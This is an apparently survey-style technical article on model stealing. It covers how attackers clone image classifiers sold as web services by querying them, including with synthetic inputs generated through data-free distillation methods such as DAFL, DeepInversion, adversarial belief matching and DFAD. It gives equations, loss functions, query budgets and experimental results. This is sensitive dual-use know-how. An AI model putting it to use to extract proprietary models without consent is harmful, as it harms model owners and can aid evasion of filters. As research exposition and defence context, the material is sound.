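# Data-free knowledge distillation in model stealing: choosing queries by confidence and by disagreement

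## Model stealing before 2019 and its need for data

Model stealing, also called model extraction, means querying a machine-learning model and training a copy on its outputs. Companies often sell access to a model over the web. The customer sends an input and receives a prediction, but the model itself stays on the server. An attacker can pose as a customer, collect enough predictions from this model, called the victim, and train a second model, called the clone, to reproduce them.

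The attacker needs inputs to send to the victim model, and good ones may be hard to find if that model was trained on private or rare data. From 2020 on, some attackers addressed this problem, which earlier attacks had left open, by generating artificial inputs with methods from data-free knowledge distillation, a way of compressing a model whose training data is unavailable. *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on defences, divides these attacks into those whose queries maximise the confidence of a prediction and those whose queries maximise the discrepancy between the outputs of victim and clone.

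### What a classifier returns

Most of this research concerns image classifiers. For an input $x$, a classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ real numbers, the logits $a_1, \dots, a_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{a_j}}$$

The class with the largest probability is the top label. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and lorry, and the logits for a photograph are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the top label is cat. A service may return all three probabilities, which is a soft label, or just the word "cat", which is a hard label. The soft label holds more information, since it also shows that dog is more probable than lorry. It determines the logits only up to an added constant, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged.

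### Distillation

Knowledge distillation trains a student network on the soft labels of a teacher network, which is usually larger. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean set out the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). The teacher's owner runs it over a "transfer set" of inputs, records its soft labels and adjusts the student's weights until the student's outputs are close to those labels. The teacher's original training set works well as the transfer set.

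Closeness needs a measure. If $p$ is the teacher's output and $q$ the student's, the two common choices are the cross-entropy $H$ and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$H(p, q) = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence is zero exactly when the two distributions coincide. It differs from the cross-entropy only by the entropy of the teacher's output $p$, which does not depend on the student's weights, so minimising either one trains the student in the same way, as Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz note in *Knockoff Nets* (2018). This holds only for fixed inputs. Optimising the inputs as well changes the entropy of $p$, so the two losses are no longer equivalent.

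A confident teacher puts nearly all its probability on one class and leaves little to learn from the others. Distillation therefore divides the logits by a temperature $T > 1$ before the softmax. At $T = 2$ the photograph's probabilities become roughly 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Where the true label $y$ is available too, the full loss, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives it, is

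$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\, H(y, q) + \alpha\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(p^{(T)} \,\|\, q^{(T)}\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the balance between true labels and soft labels, and the superscript marks outputs at temperature $T$. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the gradients from the soft labels, which shrink as $1/T^2$. Without this factor, changing the temperature would also change the balance.

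### Distillation without the owner's consent

A distiller normally has white-box access to the teacher, so he can read its weights and compute gradients through it, and he usually has its training data as well. An attacker has black-box access and sees only the outputs. Orekondy and colleagues treat distillation as the special case of stealing in which the attacker already has strong knowledge of the victim. Their own attacker has no true labels or logits, so the loss reduces to one term, the cross-entropy between the victim's probabilities and the clone's. The attacker can still soften the victim's probabilities without the logits. Raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling gives the same distribution as dividing the logits by the temperature $T$. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues define distillation this way in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*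 (2019).

The threat model, which states what the attacker knows and can do, varies a little from paper to paper. Typically the attacker may submit any input of the right format and receives a soft label, or a hard label in stricter versions. The attacker does not know the victim's weights, architecture or training data, and in *Knockoff Nets* does not even know what the classes stand for. Queries cost money and may attract attention, so papers state a query budget. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) mentions avoiding query charges, learning about private training data, and evading a spam or malware filter as motives. Jagielski and colleagues group such aims under theft and reconnaissance.

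The distinction matters because a thief and a scout want different clones. The thief wants accuracy, the probability that the clone $C$ gives the correct label. The scout is more likely to want fidelity, the probability that it gives the same label as the victim $V$, right or wrong:

$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr\big[\arg\max C(x) = y\big], \qquad \text{fidelity} = \Pr\big[\arg\max C(x) = \arg\max V(x)\big]$$

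Accuracy and fidelity conflict when the victim is imperfect. If the victim is right on 95.5% of test images, a clone that makes no mistakes has a fidelity of only 95.5%, while a clone with perfect fidelity repeats all of the victim's errors. Most work on neural networks reports accuracy, often as normalised accuracy (the clone's accuracy divided by the victim's).

Perfect agreement on every possible input is a much harder goal. Jagielski and colleagues construct two-layer networks of width $3k$ that take on the order of $p^k$ queries to copy exactly, where $p$ is the number of values an input feature can have (256 for an ordinary pixel). In practice, an attacker has to aim for agreement on a narrower range of inputs and must find inputs in that range.

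### Equations, seeds and borrowed photographs

The attack by Tramèr and colleagues needed no data. For example, logistic regression is a simple two-class model that outputs $\sigma(w \cdot x + \beta)$ with $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The attacker can invert $\sigma$, so each reply gives one linear equation in the unknown weights $w$ and $\beta$. With $d$ input features there are $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ random queries are enough to solve for them. On the paper's datasets this took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents on Google's platform at the time.

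The same idea works on small neural networks, with numerical optimisation instead of exact algebra. Against a network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 random queries produced a clone that agreed with the victim on 99.96% of test inputs. But the attacker has to know what type of model he is copying, and the number of queries grows with the number of parameters. A large image classifier has millions of parameters. The 2019 conference version of *Knockoff Nets* reports that Orekondy and colleagues got chance-level performance when they tried the approach on their image classifiers.

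Random queries also let down Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They sent Gaussian noise to the victim and found that clones could not learn from the replies, probably, they thought, because noise does not represent the kind of input the victim was built for. Their alternative, Jacobian-based dataset augmentation, starts from a few real examples:

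1. The attacker collects a small seed set, for instance ten images of each digit.
2. He asks the victim for the top label of every image in the set.
3. He trains the clone on these labels.
4. From each image $x$ he makes a new one, $x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\big(J_C(x)[\tilde V(x)]\big)$, adds it to the set and returns to step 2.

$J_C$ is the clone's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to the pixels, and $[\tilde V(x)]$ selects the row for the label that the victim returned. Each pixel moves by a small step $\lambda$ in the direction that raises the clone's score for that label. The derivatives come from the clone, which the attacker owns, so this step uses no queries. The attacker must still query the victim to label the new images, and the set doubles with each round, so 100 seed images become 6,400 after six rounds.

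The victim in the main experiment was a digit classifier with 94.97% accuracy, hosted on the servers of the company MetaMind. Starting from 150 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the clone went from 24.86% accuracy to 81.20% in six rounds. A second clone, which started from 100 digits that the researchers wrote on a laptop trackpad, reached 67.00%. Both accuracies are too low for theft, but Papernot and colleagues wanted the clones for reconnaissance, to craft adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that cause a wrong prediction. At the strongest alteration they report for this test, the victim misclassified 84.24% of the examples made with the first clone and 78.72% of those made with the second, a much smaller gap than the one in accuracy. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) describes the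 method's success at model stealing as limited to small datasets.

*Knockoff Nets* introduced KnockoffNets, an attack that uses surrogate data, real inputs that stand in for the victim's training set. The attacker sends the victim a random sample from a large public collection of photographs and trains the clone on the replies. Orekondy and colleagues attacked four classifiers with 60,000 photographs each from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. The clone's accuracy was 75.4% against the victim's 78.8% for 256 kinds of everyday object, and 68.0% against 76.5% for 200 bird species, although only about 1% of those species appear among ImageNet's categories. The clone of an indoor-scene classifier reached 66.5% against 74.9%, and that of a classifier for diabetic eye disease 47.7% against 58.1%. Normalised accuracy, the clone's accuracy divided by the victim's,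 ranged from 0.82 to 0.96. The attack also worked when the victim did not return full soft labels. The clone of the everyday-object classifier kept 0.76 to 0.84 of the original performance when trained on only the top label, and 0.96 when trained on the top five probabilities.

These are strong results for pictures mostly unrelated to the victim's task, but it helped the attacker that victim and clone both began as networks already trained on ImageNet. Atli and colleagues re-examined the attack in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019). According to a survey, *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), they found that it worked well even across different architectures, provided both models started from pre-trained networks. The attack also needed pictures of faces to copy a commercial face-analysis service, which returned nothing useful for images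 without one. Orekondy and colleagues had to assemble collections of faces first, and then copied the service at 0.76 to 0.82 of its accuracy for $30 in queries. KnockoffNets nevertheless remains a benchmark, and *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses it as one of its two attacks.

Orekondy and colleagues also described an adaptive version of the attack, in which a learning algorithm chose categories of photographs to send and received a reward after each reply. One reward was for certainty, measured as the gap between the victim's two highest probabilities. Another was for diversity, to keep the algorithm from dwelling on a single class. A third was for high loss, meaning that the clone's prediction was far from the victim's. Confidence and disagreement were therefore both used to select real images before any attack used them to make synthetic ones.

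How much the rewards helped depended on the pool. When it included the victim's own training images, rewarding certainty alone worked best, and the attack on the bird classifier needed 10,000 queries to match random choice with 60,000. When the pool was ImageNet or a similar outside collection, every reward brought little or no improvement, because a selection rule can choose only from the images in the pool.

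### How close the data has to be

Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, measured how much the choice of surrogate data matters. One victim model classified CIFAR-10, small colour photographs in ten classes, and the other classified SVHN, photographs of house-number digits. They queried each victim with several datasets, using at most 50,000 distinct images from each, and with random noise as a control. They trained clones on the soft labels with the KL divergence, trying temperatures of 1, 3, 5 and 10. The table gives the clones' accuracy on the victim's test set.

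| Source of queries | CIFAR-10 victim (95.5%) | SVHN victim (96.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | not tested |
| SVHN | 66.6% | 96.3% |
| MNIST | 37.2% | 89.5% |
| Random noise | 10.0% | 84.1% |

For the CIFAR-10 victim, the clone's accuracy depends largely on where the queries come from. With queries from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes but comes from the same parent collection of small web images as CIFAR-10, the clone is two percentage points less accurate than the victim. With the house numbers of SVHN, the gap is nearly 29 points, even at the best settings found. With MNIST, whose grey digits had to be enlarged and copied into three colour channels, the clone has less than half the victim's accuracy. Noise gives 10.0%, which is chance level for ten classes. Truong and colleagues also mixed CIFAR-10 images with images from SVHN or MNIST, and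 the clone's accuracy fell as the share of SVHN or MNIST images rose.

For the SVHN victim, photographs of animals and vehicles work almost as well as house numbers, and pure noise yields a clone with 84.1% accuracy. Truong and colleagues suggest that recognising digits is a simpler task, with simpler internal representations that a clone can learn even from random inputs. The table gives some support to this. The distance between the two datasets cannot alone explain the results, because it is the same in both directions, yet the clone reaches 96.0% when CIFAR-10 images are used to query the SVHN victim and only 66.6% when the roles are reversed. Nor can the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images explain the results with noise, which was equally uninformative in both experiments but produced a good clone of the SVHN victim and a useless clone of the CIFAR-10 victim. Truong and colleagues offer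 their explanation as a hypothesis, and two datasets are weak evidence for a general law about difficulty, but the result is a reason for caution with any attack that has only been shown to work on digits.

KnockoffNets probably did well with unrelated photographs because ImageNet is large and varied, and the clones in *Knockoff Nets* had already been trained on it. SVHN contains only digits, which probably explains why it did so badly against CIFAR-10. An attacker who wants to copy a classifier of everyday objects can probably manage with public photographs. Suitable data is hardest to find for models whose value lies in data that nobody else has, and Truong and colleagues argue that these are often the models most worth stealing. They suspect that, for a hard task, finding a good surrogate dataset may be nearly as expensive as training a model from scratch.

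Jagielski and colleagues had accepted this limit. They assumed that the attacker could collect public unlabelled data, which is reasonable if the attacker already has images to label. They left it to future work to see whether generative models could remove the assumption. Truong and colleagues removed it with a generator, a neural network that turns random noise into synthetic inputs, but their attack needed millions of queries. The idea of training a generator against a classifier came from distillation, where the owner of the teacher had its weights and gradients and lacked only the data.

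## 2019: Synthetic inputs that the teacher classifies with confidence

A company may release a trained image classifier but keep its training photographs, because they show patients or customers or because there are too many to transfer. Anyone who wants a smaller version for a phone then has the teacher and its weights but no transfer set. Random noise is again of little use. *Data-Free Learning of Student Networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used noise to distill a teacher on CIFAR-10, and the student's accuracy was only 14.89%. The alternative is to construct inputs from information inside the teacher.

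### Inputs recovered from activations and weights

In *Data-Free Knowledge Distillation for Deep Neural Networks*, Lopes, Fenu and Starner (2017) proposed that the owner of a teacher model publish metadata summarizing the teacher's activations (the numbers its internal units compute). The owner records this summary after training by running the training data through the teacher. Whoever compresses the model draws a target from the summary, starts with an image of Gaussian noise, and changes the pixels by gradient descent until the teacher's activations are close to the target. Repeating this many times produces a synthetic dataset.

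Lopes and colleagues ran their main tests on MNIST. The teacher was LeNet-5, a small convolutional network with 98.91% accuracy, and the student had half as many filters. With records of only the teacher's top-layer activations, the student reached 77.30% accuracy. They explain that many different images produce the same top-layer activations, so those activations do not determine the image. Statistics for all layers raised the accuracy to 85.61%, and a compressed record for each pair of connected layers raised it to 92.47%. But the teacher's owner has to compute these records from the training data and choose to release them, which few do.

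Nayak, Mopuri and colleagues (2019), in *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation in Deep Networks*, managed without metadata. They start from the last layer of the teacher, which holds one weight vector $w_k$ for each class $k$. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of weight vectors, $C(i,j) = w_i \cdot w_j / (\|w_i\| \|w_j\|)$, as a measure of how alike the teacher's classes are.
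2. For each class, draw target probability vectors $y$ from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over probability vectors. Its parameters come from that class's row of $C$, so a target for "cat" tends to leave more probability for "dog" than for "lorry".
3. For each target, start from noise and adjust the pixels until the cross-entropy between $y$ and the teacher's output is small.
4. Train the student on the resulting images, which Nayak and colleagues call data impressions.

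On MNIST, the student reached 98.77% accuracy, compared with the teacher's 99.34%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothing, the student reached 79.62% and the teacher 90.84%. On CIFAR-10, the student reached 69.56% and the teacher 83.03%. The same CIFAR-10 student reached 80.08% when trained with real data.

Nayak and colleagues also tried an older kind of target that puts all the probability on one class. Students trained on images synthesized for that target did much worse on all three datasets, and adding more of these images helped little. Maximum confidence was therefore not the best target even in this early work, probably because it discards what the teacher has learned about which classes are alike.

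The method is also slow, because every image needs its own optimisation. Han, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness and Diversity Seeking Data-Free Knowledge Distillation*, needed more than four hours to make 40,000 data impressions for CIFAR-10. Their teacher had about thirteen times as many parameters as the one in the original experiment, and their student reached 10.5% accuracy, close to chance.

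### DAFL: the teacher as a fixed discriminator

Chen and colleagues replaced the separate optimisations with a generator, which can produce any number of images once it is trained. Their method, DAFL (data-free learning), borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to make images while a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. A discriminator cannot be trained without real images, so Chen and colleagues used the teacher in its place and kept the teacher's weights fixed. The teacher's outputs indicate an image's class but not whether the image is real, so they scored the generated images by three properties they expected of a teacher's response to its training data.

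Let the generator turn $n$ noise vectors into images $x^1, \dots, x^n$, and let $p^i$ be the teacher's probabilities for image $x^i$. The one-hot loss rewards confidence. It treats the teacher's top label $t^i$ as the true label and measures the cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{oh} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(t^i, p^i) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \max_k p^i_k$$

The activation loss rewards strong internal responses, on the assumption that filters trained on real patterns react more to those patterns than to arbitrary input. Here $f^i$ is the list of features just before the teacher's final layer, and the norm adds up their absolute values:

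$$\mathcal{L}_{a} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|f^i\|_1$$

The information entropy loss, also known as the class-balance loss, looks at the batch as a whole. It averages the teacher's outputs and rewards an average that is spread evenly over the classes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{ie} = -H(\bar p) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar p_k \log \bar p_k, \qquad \bar p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p^i$$

Chen and colleagues also divide the entropy by the number of classes, which only changes its scale. The generator minimises $\mathcal{L}_{oh} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_a + \beta \mathcal{L}_{ie}$, with weights of $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 5$ on MNIST. Training alternates between the two networks:

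1. Draw a batch of noise vectors, generate images and run them through the teacher.
2. Compute the three losses, pass their gradient back through the teacher to the generator, and update the generator.
3. Draw new noise vectors, generate images and run them through both teacher and student.
4. Update the student to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's, and return to step 1.

Chen and colleagues note that a teacher's parameters and architecture may be unknown, except for its input and output. Steps 3 and 4 would still work in that case, but step 2 would not, because the gradient must pass through every layer of the teacher and the activation loss requires the teacher's internal features.

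The method did well with full access to the teacher. On CIFAR-10, where the ResNet-34 teacher scored 95.58%, a smaller ResNet-18 student reached 92.22%, compared with 94.34% when distilled on the real training images. On CIFAR-100, the teacher scored 77.84% and the student 74.47%, compared with 76.87% when distilled on real images. Chen and colleagues also tried real CIFAR-100 images as a substitute for CIFAR-10 and got 90.65%, less than with synthetic images. Truong and colleagues got a better result than either with the same substitute, so the comparison is not decisive. A student with the teacher's architecture reached 93.21% on CIFAR-10, and Chen and colleagues observed that their method could come close to replicating the teacher in that case.

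### Why confidence needs a class-balance term

Suppose the teacher classifies images into three classes and scores both images in a batch of two (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). The one-hot loss is $-\ln 0.90 \approx 0.105$. The average output is also (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), with an entropy of 0.39. If the generator then changes the second image so that the teacher scores it (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), the one-hot loss is still 0.105, because the teacher is just as confident as before. The average output becomes (0.475, 0.475, 0.05), and its entropy rises to 0.86.

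If one class is easier to produce than the others, the generator can thus minimise the one-hot loss by producing only that class, and the student will learn little about the rest. The entropy term alone is not enough either, because two images scored (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) have the highest possible entropy, 1.10, although the teacher cannot classify either of them. Only the two terms together favour images that the teacher classifies with confidence and that vary in class.

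Chen and colleagues tested the losses separately and in combination on MNIST, with these results for the student:

| Losses used to train the generator | Student accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained generator) | 88.01% |
| One-hot | 78.77% |
| Activation | 15.95% |
| Entropy | 88.14% |
| One-hot and activation | 42.07% |
| Activation and entropy | 95.53% |
| One-hot and entropy | 97.25% |
| All three | 98.20% |

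Training the generator for confidence alone made the student nine points worse than not training the generator at all, which Chen and colleagues attribute to unbalanced classes. Training it for entropy alone made almost no difference, perhaps because the generator could satisfy that objective with ambiguous images. Training it for both improved the student by more than nine points over the untrained generator.

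The activation loss greatly reduced accuracy when used without the entropy term, and added less than one point when combined with the other two losses. Han and colleagues found that its value differed widely between an MNIST teacher (−7.96) and a CIFAR-10 teacher (−0.17), concluded that it did not seem useful, and left it out of their own method.

A generator can balance its classes without producing varied images within each class. One that made only ten images, one for each digit, could minimise both the one-hot loss and the entropy loss. Han and colleagues observed something close to this when they reran DAFL on MNIST, training the generator first and the student afterwards. The student reached 93.9% accuracy after 20 epochs of generator training, 73.4% after 200 and 66% after 600, while a measure of the images' diversity fell by more than half. In Chen and colleagues' alternating procedure,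 the student learns from a generator that keeps changing, which may have protected it from the worst of this. The CIFAR-10 student's accuracy also depended on the learning rate, ranging from 82% to 90.4% over three settings.

Han and colleagues think the instability arises because the one-hot loss sharpens the teacher's outputs while the entropy loss flattens them. A batch of confident predictions spread evenly over the classes can satisfy both losses, but they conflict if the generator raises the batch entropy by making each image more ambiguous. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Close Shortcut Wins Long*, identify the same conflict as a cause of unstable training. They also find that generators favour classes on which the teacher is strong. Halfway through training on CIFAR-10, generated images of birds and frogs were fairly clear, while those of weaker classes still looked like abstract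 noise.

### Batch-normalisation statistics

*Dreaming to Distill* (Yin, Molchanov and colleagues, 2019) found that many networks already contain a record much like the one Lopes and colleagues wanted owners to publish. Most convolutional networks use batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations by their mean and variance over the current batch of training images. The layer also keeps running averages of these means and variances for use after training, so the released model includes them. *The Knowledge Within* (2019) independently proposed using them to make synthetic data.

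Yin and colleagues' method, DeepInversion, has no generator. It starts from noise, picks a class $y$ for each image, and adjusts the pixels to minimise

$$H(y, p(x)) + R_{prior}(x) + \alpha_f \sum_{l} \Big( \big\|\mu_l(x) - \hat\mu_l\big\|_2 + \big\|\sigma_l^2(x) - \hat\sigma_l^2\big\|_2 \Big)$$

The first term rewards confidence in the chosen class, and choosing the classes in advance keeps them balanced. $R_{prior}$ penalises rough textures and extreme pixel values. The sum compares the mean $\mu_l$ and variance $\sigma_l^2$ of the synthetic batch in each layer $l$ with the stored values $\hat\mu_l$ and $\hat\sigma_l^2$.

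An experiment on CIFAR-10 added the terms one at a time, again with a ResNet-34 teacher and a ResNet-18 student. With the confidence term alone, the student reached 13.61% accuracy, scarcely better than chance. Adding the penalty on unnatural pixels raised this to 29.98%, and adding the batch-normalisation statistics raised it to 91.43%. The method also worked on ImageNet, whose images are far larger. A new network trained on 140,000 synthetic images reached 73.8% accuracy, against 77.26% for its teacher. Generating 215,000 images took about 2,800 GPU-hours, though starting at low resolution cut this by a factor of more than ten.

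DAFL reached a similar accuracy on CIFAR-10 without the stored statistics, so they are not essential for small images. A convolutional generator probably restricts the images on its own, since it produces coherent patterns more readily than arbitrary pixels.

*Beyond Statistical Priors* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2026) investigated why the statistics help so much by matching those of one block of layers at a time. Matching the deepest block helped almost as much as matching all blocks together, while matching shallow blocks helped little. In deep layers the statistics of different classes form separate clusters, so He and colleagues conclude that the statistics help because they carry information about the content of the images, more than about texture. Vision transformers and other recent architectures use layer normalisation, which stores no running averages, so methods that depend on these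 averages lose much of their accuracy on such models.

### What an attacker can still compute

An attacker who sees only the teacher's outputs cannot use most of these signals. The attacker has no activation records and cannot read the last layer's weights to work out class similarities, measure the features for the activation loss, or look up the batch-normalisation statistics. The one-hot and entropy losses remain available because both depend only on the probabilities that a service returns. The results on MNIST suggest that these two losses account for most of DAFL's accuracy, but the lack of batch-normalisation statistics may matter more on harder images.

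Even then, the attacker gets only the values of the two losses, not the gradients that train the generator. If the service returns only the top label, he cannot compute the one-hot loss either. He can still count how often each class appears, and later attacks reuse the class-balance loss. The lack of gradients has become a problem for distillation too. *ZOPGA-KD* (2026), for example, assumes access only to the teacher's output logits.

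### The objection to a fixed criterion

In *Data-Free Adversarial Distillation*, Fang, Song and colleagues (2019) objected that treating confidence as the mark of a good training image is an empirical assumption. A classifier reduces a CIFAR-10 image from 3,072 numbers to ten, so a rule about the output does little to constrain the image.

Chen and colleagues reason that if synthetic images were distributed like the training data, the teacher would respond to them similarly. Their generator relies on the converse, that images with the right response will resemble the training data, which does not follow. Yin and colleagues provide a counterexample. They optimised images for one ImageNet classifier using only confidence and the penalty on unnatural pixels. That classifier assigned every image to the intended class, but another ImageNet classifier, VGG-11, did so for only 6.7% of them. Adding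 the batch-normalisation term raised VGG-11's figure to 80.1%.

When Fang and colleagues ran DAFL themselves, the student reached 88.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 61.4% on CIFAR-100, well below the published figures. They trained for 500 epochs rather than Chen and colleagues' 2,000, which may explain part of the difference. DAFL failed completely on Caltech101, a set of photographs in 101 categories. The batch size may be the cause, since the entropy loss cannot properly balance 101 classes in a batch of 64 confidently classified images. DAFL's failure on street scenes, where the task was to label every pixel, is harder to excuse. The student did no better than one trained on noise. Fang and colleagues argue that requiring a confident label for each pixel is harmful when neighbouring pixels depend on one another.

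Synthetic images can be useful without looking real. Yin and colleagues call DAFL's images "unrecognizable", yet the student trained on them reached 92.22% accuracy. Fang and colleagues say people cannot recognise their own images either.

Their other, more serious complaint is that none of DAFL's three losses depends on the student. Suppose the teacher scores an image (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and the student learns to give the same probabilities. The student has nothing more to learn from that image, but its one-hot loss is still 0.105, as it was before the student was trained. The losses therefore don't push the generator to replace it with an image that the student still gets wrong.

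Yin and colleagues' results support this criticism. When they added a term to DeepInversion that rewards disagreement between teacher and student, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 91.43% to 93.26% for one student and from 84.16% to 90.78% for a student with the smaller VGG-11 architecture. Fang and colleagues dropped the confidence criterion and trained their generator only to increase disagreement.

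## 2019: Synthetic inputs on which teacher and student disagree

Micaelli and Storkey (2019) used disagreement earlier in the same year than Fang and colleagues did. In *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, they trained a generator to find images on which the student matches the teacher poorly, and then trained the student on those images.

### Adversarial belief matching

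Let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the teacher's and the student's probabilities for an image $x$. Micaelli and Storkey measure disagreement by $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ and train both networks on it. The generator's updates increase the divergence and the student's updates reduce it. Do, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Momentum Adversarial Distillation*, write this min-max game as

$$\min_{S} \max_{G} \; \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(G(z)) \,\|\, q(G(z))\big)\Big]$$

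where $G(z)$ is the image that the generator $G$ makes from noise $z$, and $S$ is the student. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Draw a batch of noise vectors, generate images and run them through teacher and student.
2. Pass the gradient of the divergence back through both networks to the generator, and update the generator once to increase the divergence.
3. Keep a batch of generated images fixed and update the student ten times to reduce the divergence on it.

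The ten updates let the student catch up with the teacher on the current images, so the generator can only increase disagreement by producing different images. The method has no class-balance loss, but Micaelli and Storkey found that the images were still spread almost evenly over the classes, because a teacher whose answers vary is harder for the student to match.

The order of $p$ and $q$ in the divergence matters. $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ becomes very large if the teacher gives a class high probability and the student gives it almost none, so the student learns to keep some probability on every class. This stops the generator from too easily finding inputs where the divergence is large. When Micaelli and Storkey swapped $p$ and $q$, or used a symmetric measure, the student's accuracy dropped significantly.

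They illustrate the game with a two-dimensional, three-class problem. They move a set of points directly instead of training a generator, and the points start far from the teacher's training data. The points travel along the decision boundaries, the lines where the top label changes, because the student is most often wrong there. Once the student's boundaries match the teacher's, some points leave them and find isolated pockets of another class. After a few steps the two sets of boundaries are indistinguishable. A plane is much easier to search than the space of CIFAR-10 images, which has 3,072 dimensions.

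In the main test on CIFAR-10, the teacher had 2.2 million parameters and 94.73% accuracy, and the student had 0.2 million parameters. With no data, the student reached 83.69%, compared with 81.25% when distilled on 200 real images per class and 91.04% when trained on the full labelled dataset. A student with 0.7 million parameters reached 89.71% without data. On SVHN, the smaller student reached 94.06% without data, compared with 95.88% when distilled on all 73,000 real images. Micaelli and Storkey chose their training settings on CIFAR-10 and reused them for SVHN, so the SVHN result better indicates what someone without any data could expect.

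The student's loss in these tests also included a term comparing where in the image the two networks' layers respond most. Leaving it out, as an attacker would have to, lowered accuracy by about two percentage points on average.

### How far disagreement selects for confidence

Suppose the teacher scores an image (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) and the student scores it (0.30, 0.35, 0.35). The divergence is

$$0.80 \ln\frac{0.80}{0.30} + 2 \times 0.10 \ln\frac{0.10}{0.35} \approx 0.785 - 0.251 \approx 0.53$$

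in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If the teacher scored the image (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) instead, the divergence from the same student would be only about 0.004. If the teacher were certain of the first class, it would be 1.20. Against an undecided student, then, the generator can increase disagreement by finding images that the teacher is sure of. When the student spreads its probability evenly over $K$ classes, the divergence equals $\ln K - H(p)$, where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the teacher's output. Maximising disagreement is then the same as minimising that entropy, which is a way of maximising confidence.

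Micaelli and Storkey's measurements are consistent with this account. During training, the teacher's top class had an average probability of about 0.8, and the student's about 0.3. They infer that the generator concentrates on images near the student's decision boundaries. They also tried adding a term that rewards the teacher's confidence, but the student's accuracy fell even at the best weight they found. They attribute this to the game already producing confident images, so that the extra term only upsets the balance between generator and student.

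The two rules do not always favour the same images. If the student is confident, with (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), and the teacher is undecided, with (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the divergence is 1.98 nats, nearly four times that of the first example. Choosing by disagreement therefore favours images on which the teacher is confident only while the student is unsure. Unlike DAFL's one-hot loss, it also does not reward images that the student has already learned.

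### DFAD and its upper bound

Fang and colleagues' method, DFAD (data-free adversarial distillation), plays the same game with a different measure, the mean absolute error. For a teacher $T$ and a student $S$ with $n$ outputs each, the discrepancy over images drawn from a distribution $P$ is

$$D(T, S; P) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\Big[\tfrac{1}{n} \big\| T(x) - S(x) \big\|_1\Big]$$

Fang and colleagues define the true discrepancy $D^*$ as the value of $D$ when $P$ is uniform over all possible images. They consider this space too large to train on, so they use the generator's images instead. They call an image hard if the two networks' outputs for it differ by a relatively large amount, and easy otherwise. Uniform sampling gives a mixture of hard and easy images, so they argue that a generator that makes only hard images has a discrepancy $D_G$ greater than $D^*$. They conclude that training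 the student to reduce this upper bound should also reduce $D^*$.

The bound holds only while the generator finds hard images. Suppose the student's error is 1.0 on 1% of all images and 0.1 on the rest, so that $D^*$ is 0.109. A generator that makes only images from the 1% gives $D_G = 1.0$, and the bound holds. The student then learns these images, and its error on them falls to 0.02. $D_G$ is now 0.02 but $D^*$ is still about 0.099, so the bound fails until the generator finds images with a larger error. Fang and colleagues recognise that hard images become easy as the student learns them, so they keep retraining the generator. But gradient steps cannot guarantee that the generator will find the remaining hard images.

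Even a valid bound would guarantee little, because almost all possible images are noise and a student could have a low $D^*$ yet be useless on photographs. The students that Fang and colleagues trained on random noise were close to chance on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. To bound the error on photographs, the generator would have to find the image on which teacher and student disagree most. The argument is therefore better read as a motivation for the method.

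DFAD alternates between five updates of the student (the imitation stage) and one update of the generator (the generation stage). Fang and colleagues warn against many more student updates, because the generator's images may not be useful and could bias the student. They chose the absolute error partly because the gradients of the KL divergence shrink as the student's outputs approach the teacher's.

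If the student learns too slowly, the generator can drift towards abnormal images that produce extreme disagreement. For this case Fang and colleagues replace the generator's loss, $-D_G$, with

$$\mathcal{L}_{GEN} = -\log(D_G + 1)$$

The logarithm multiplies the generator's gradient by $1/(D_G + 1)$. The gradient keeps 91% of its size at a discrepancy of 0.1 and 10% at a discrepancy of 9, so the generator learns more slowly when the student and teacher disagree strongly. Fang and colleagues recommend this loss for segmentation, where every pixel contributes to the estimate of $D_G$, and prefer the plain loss for classification.

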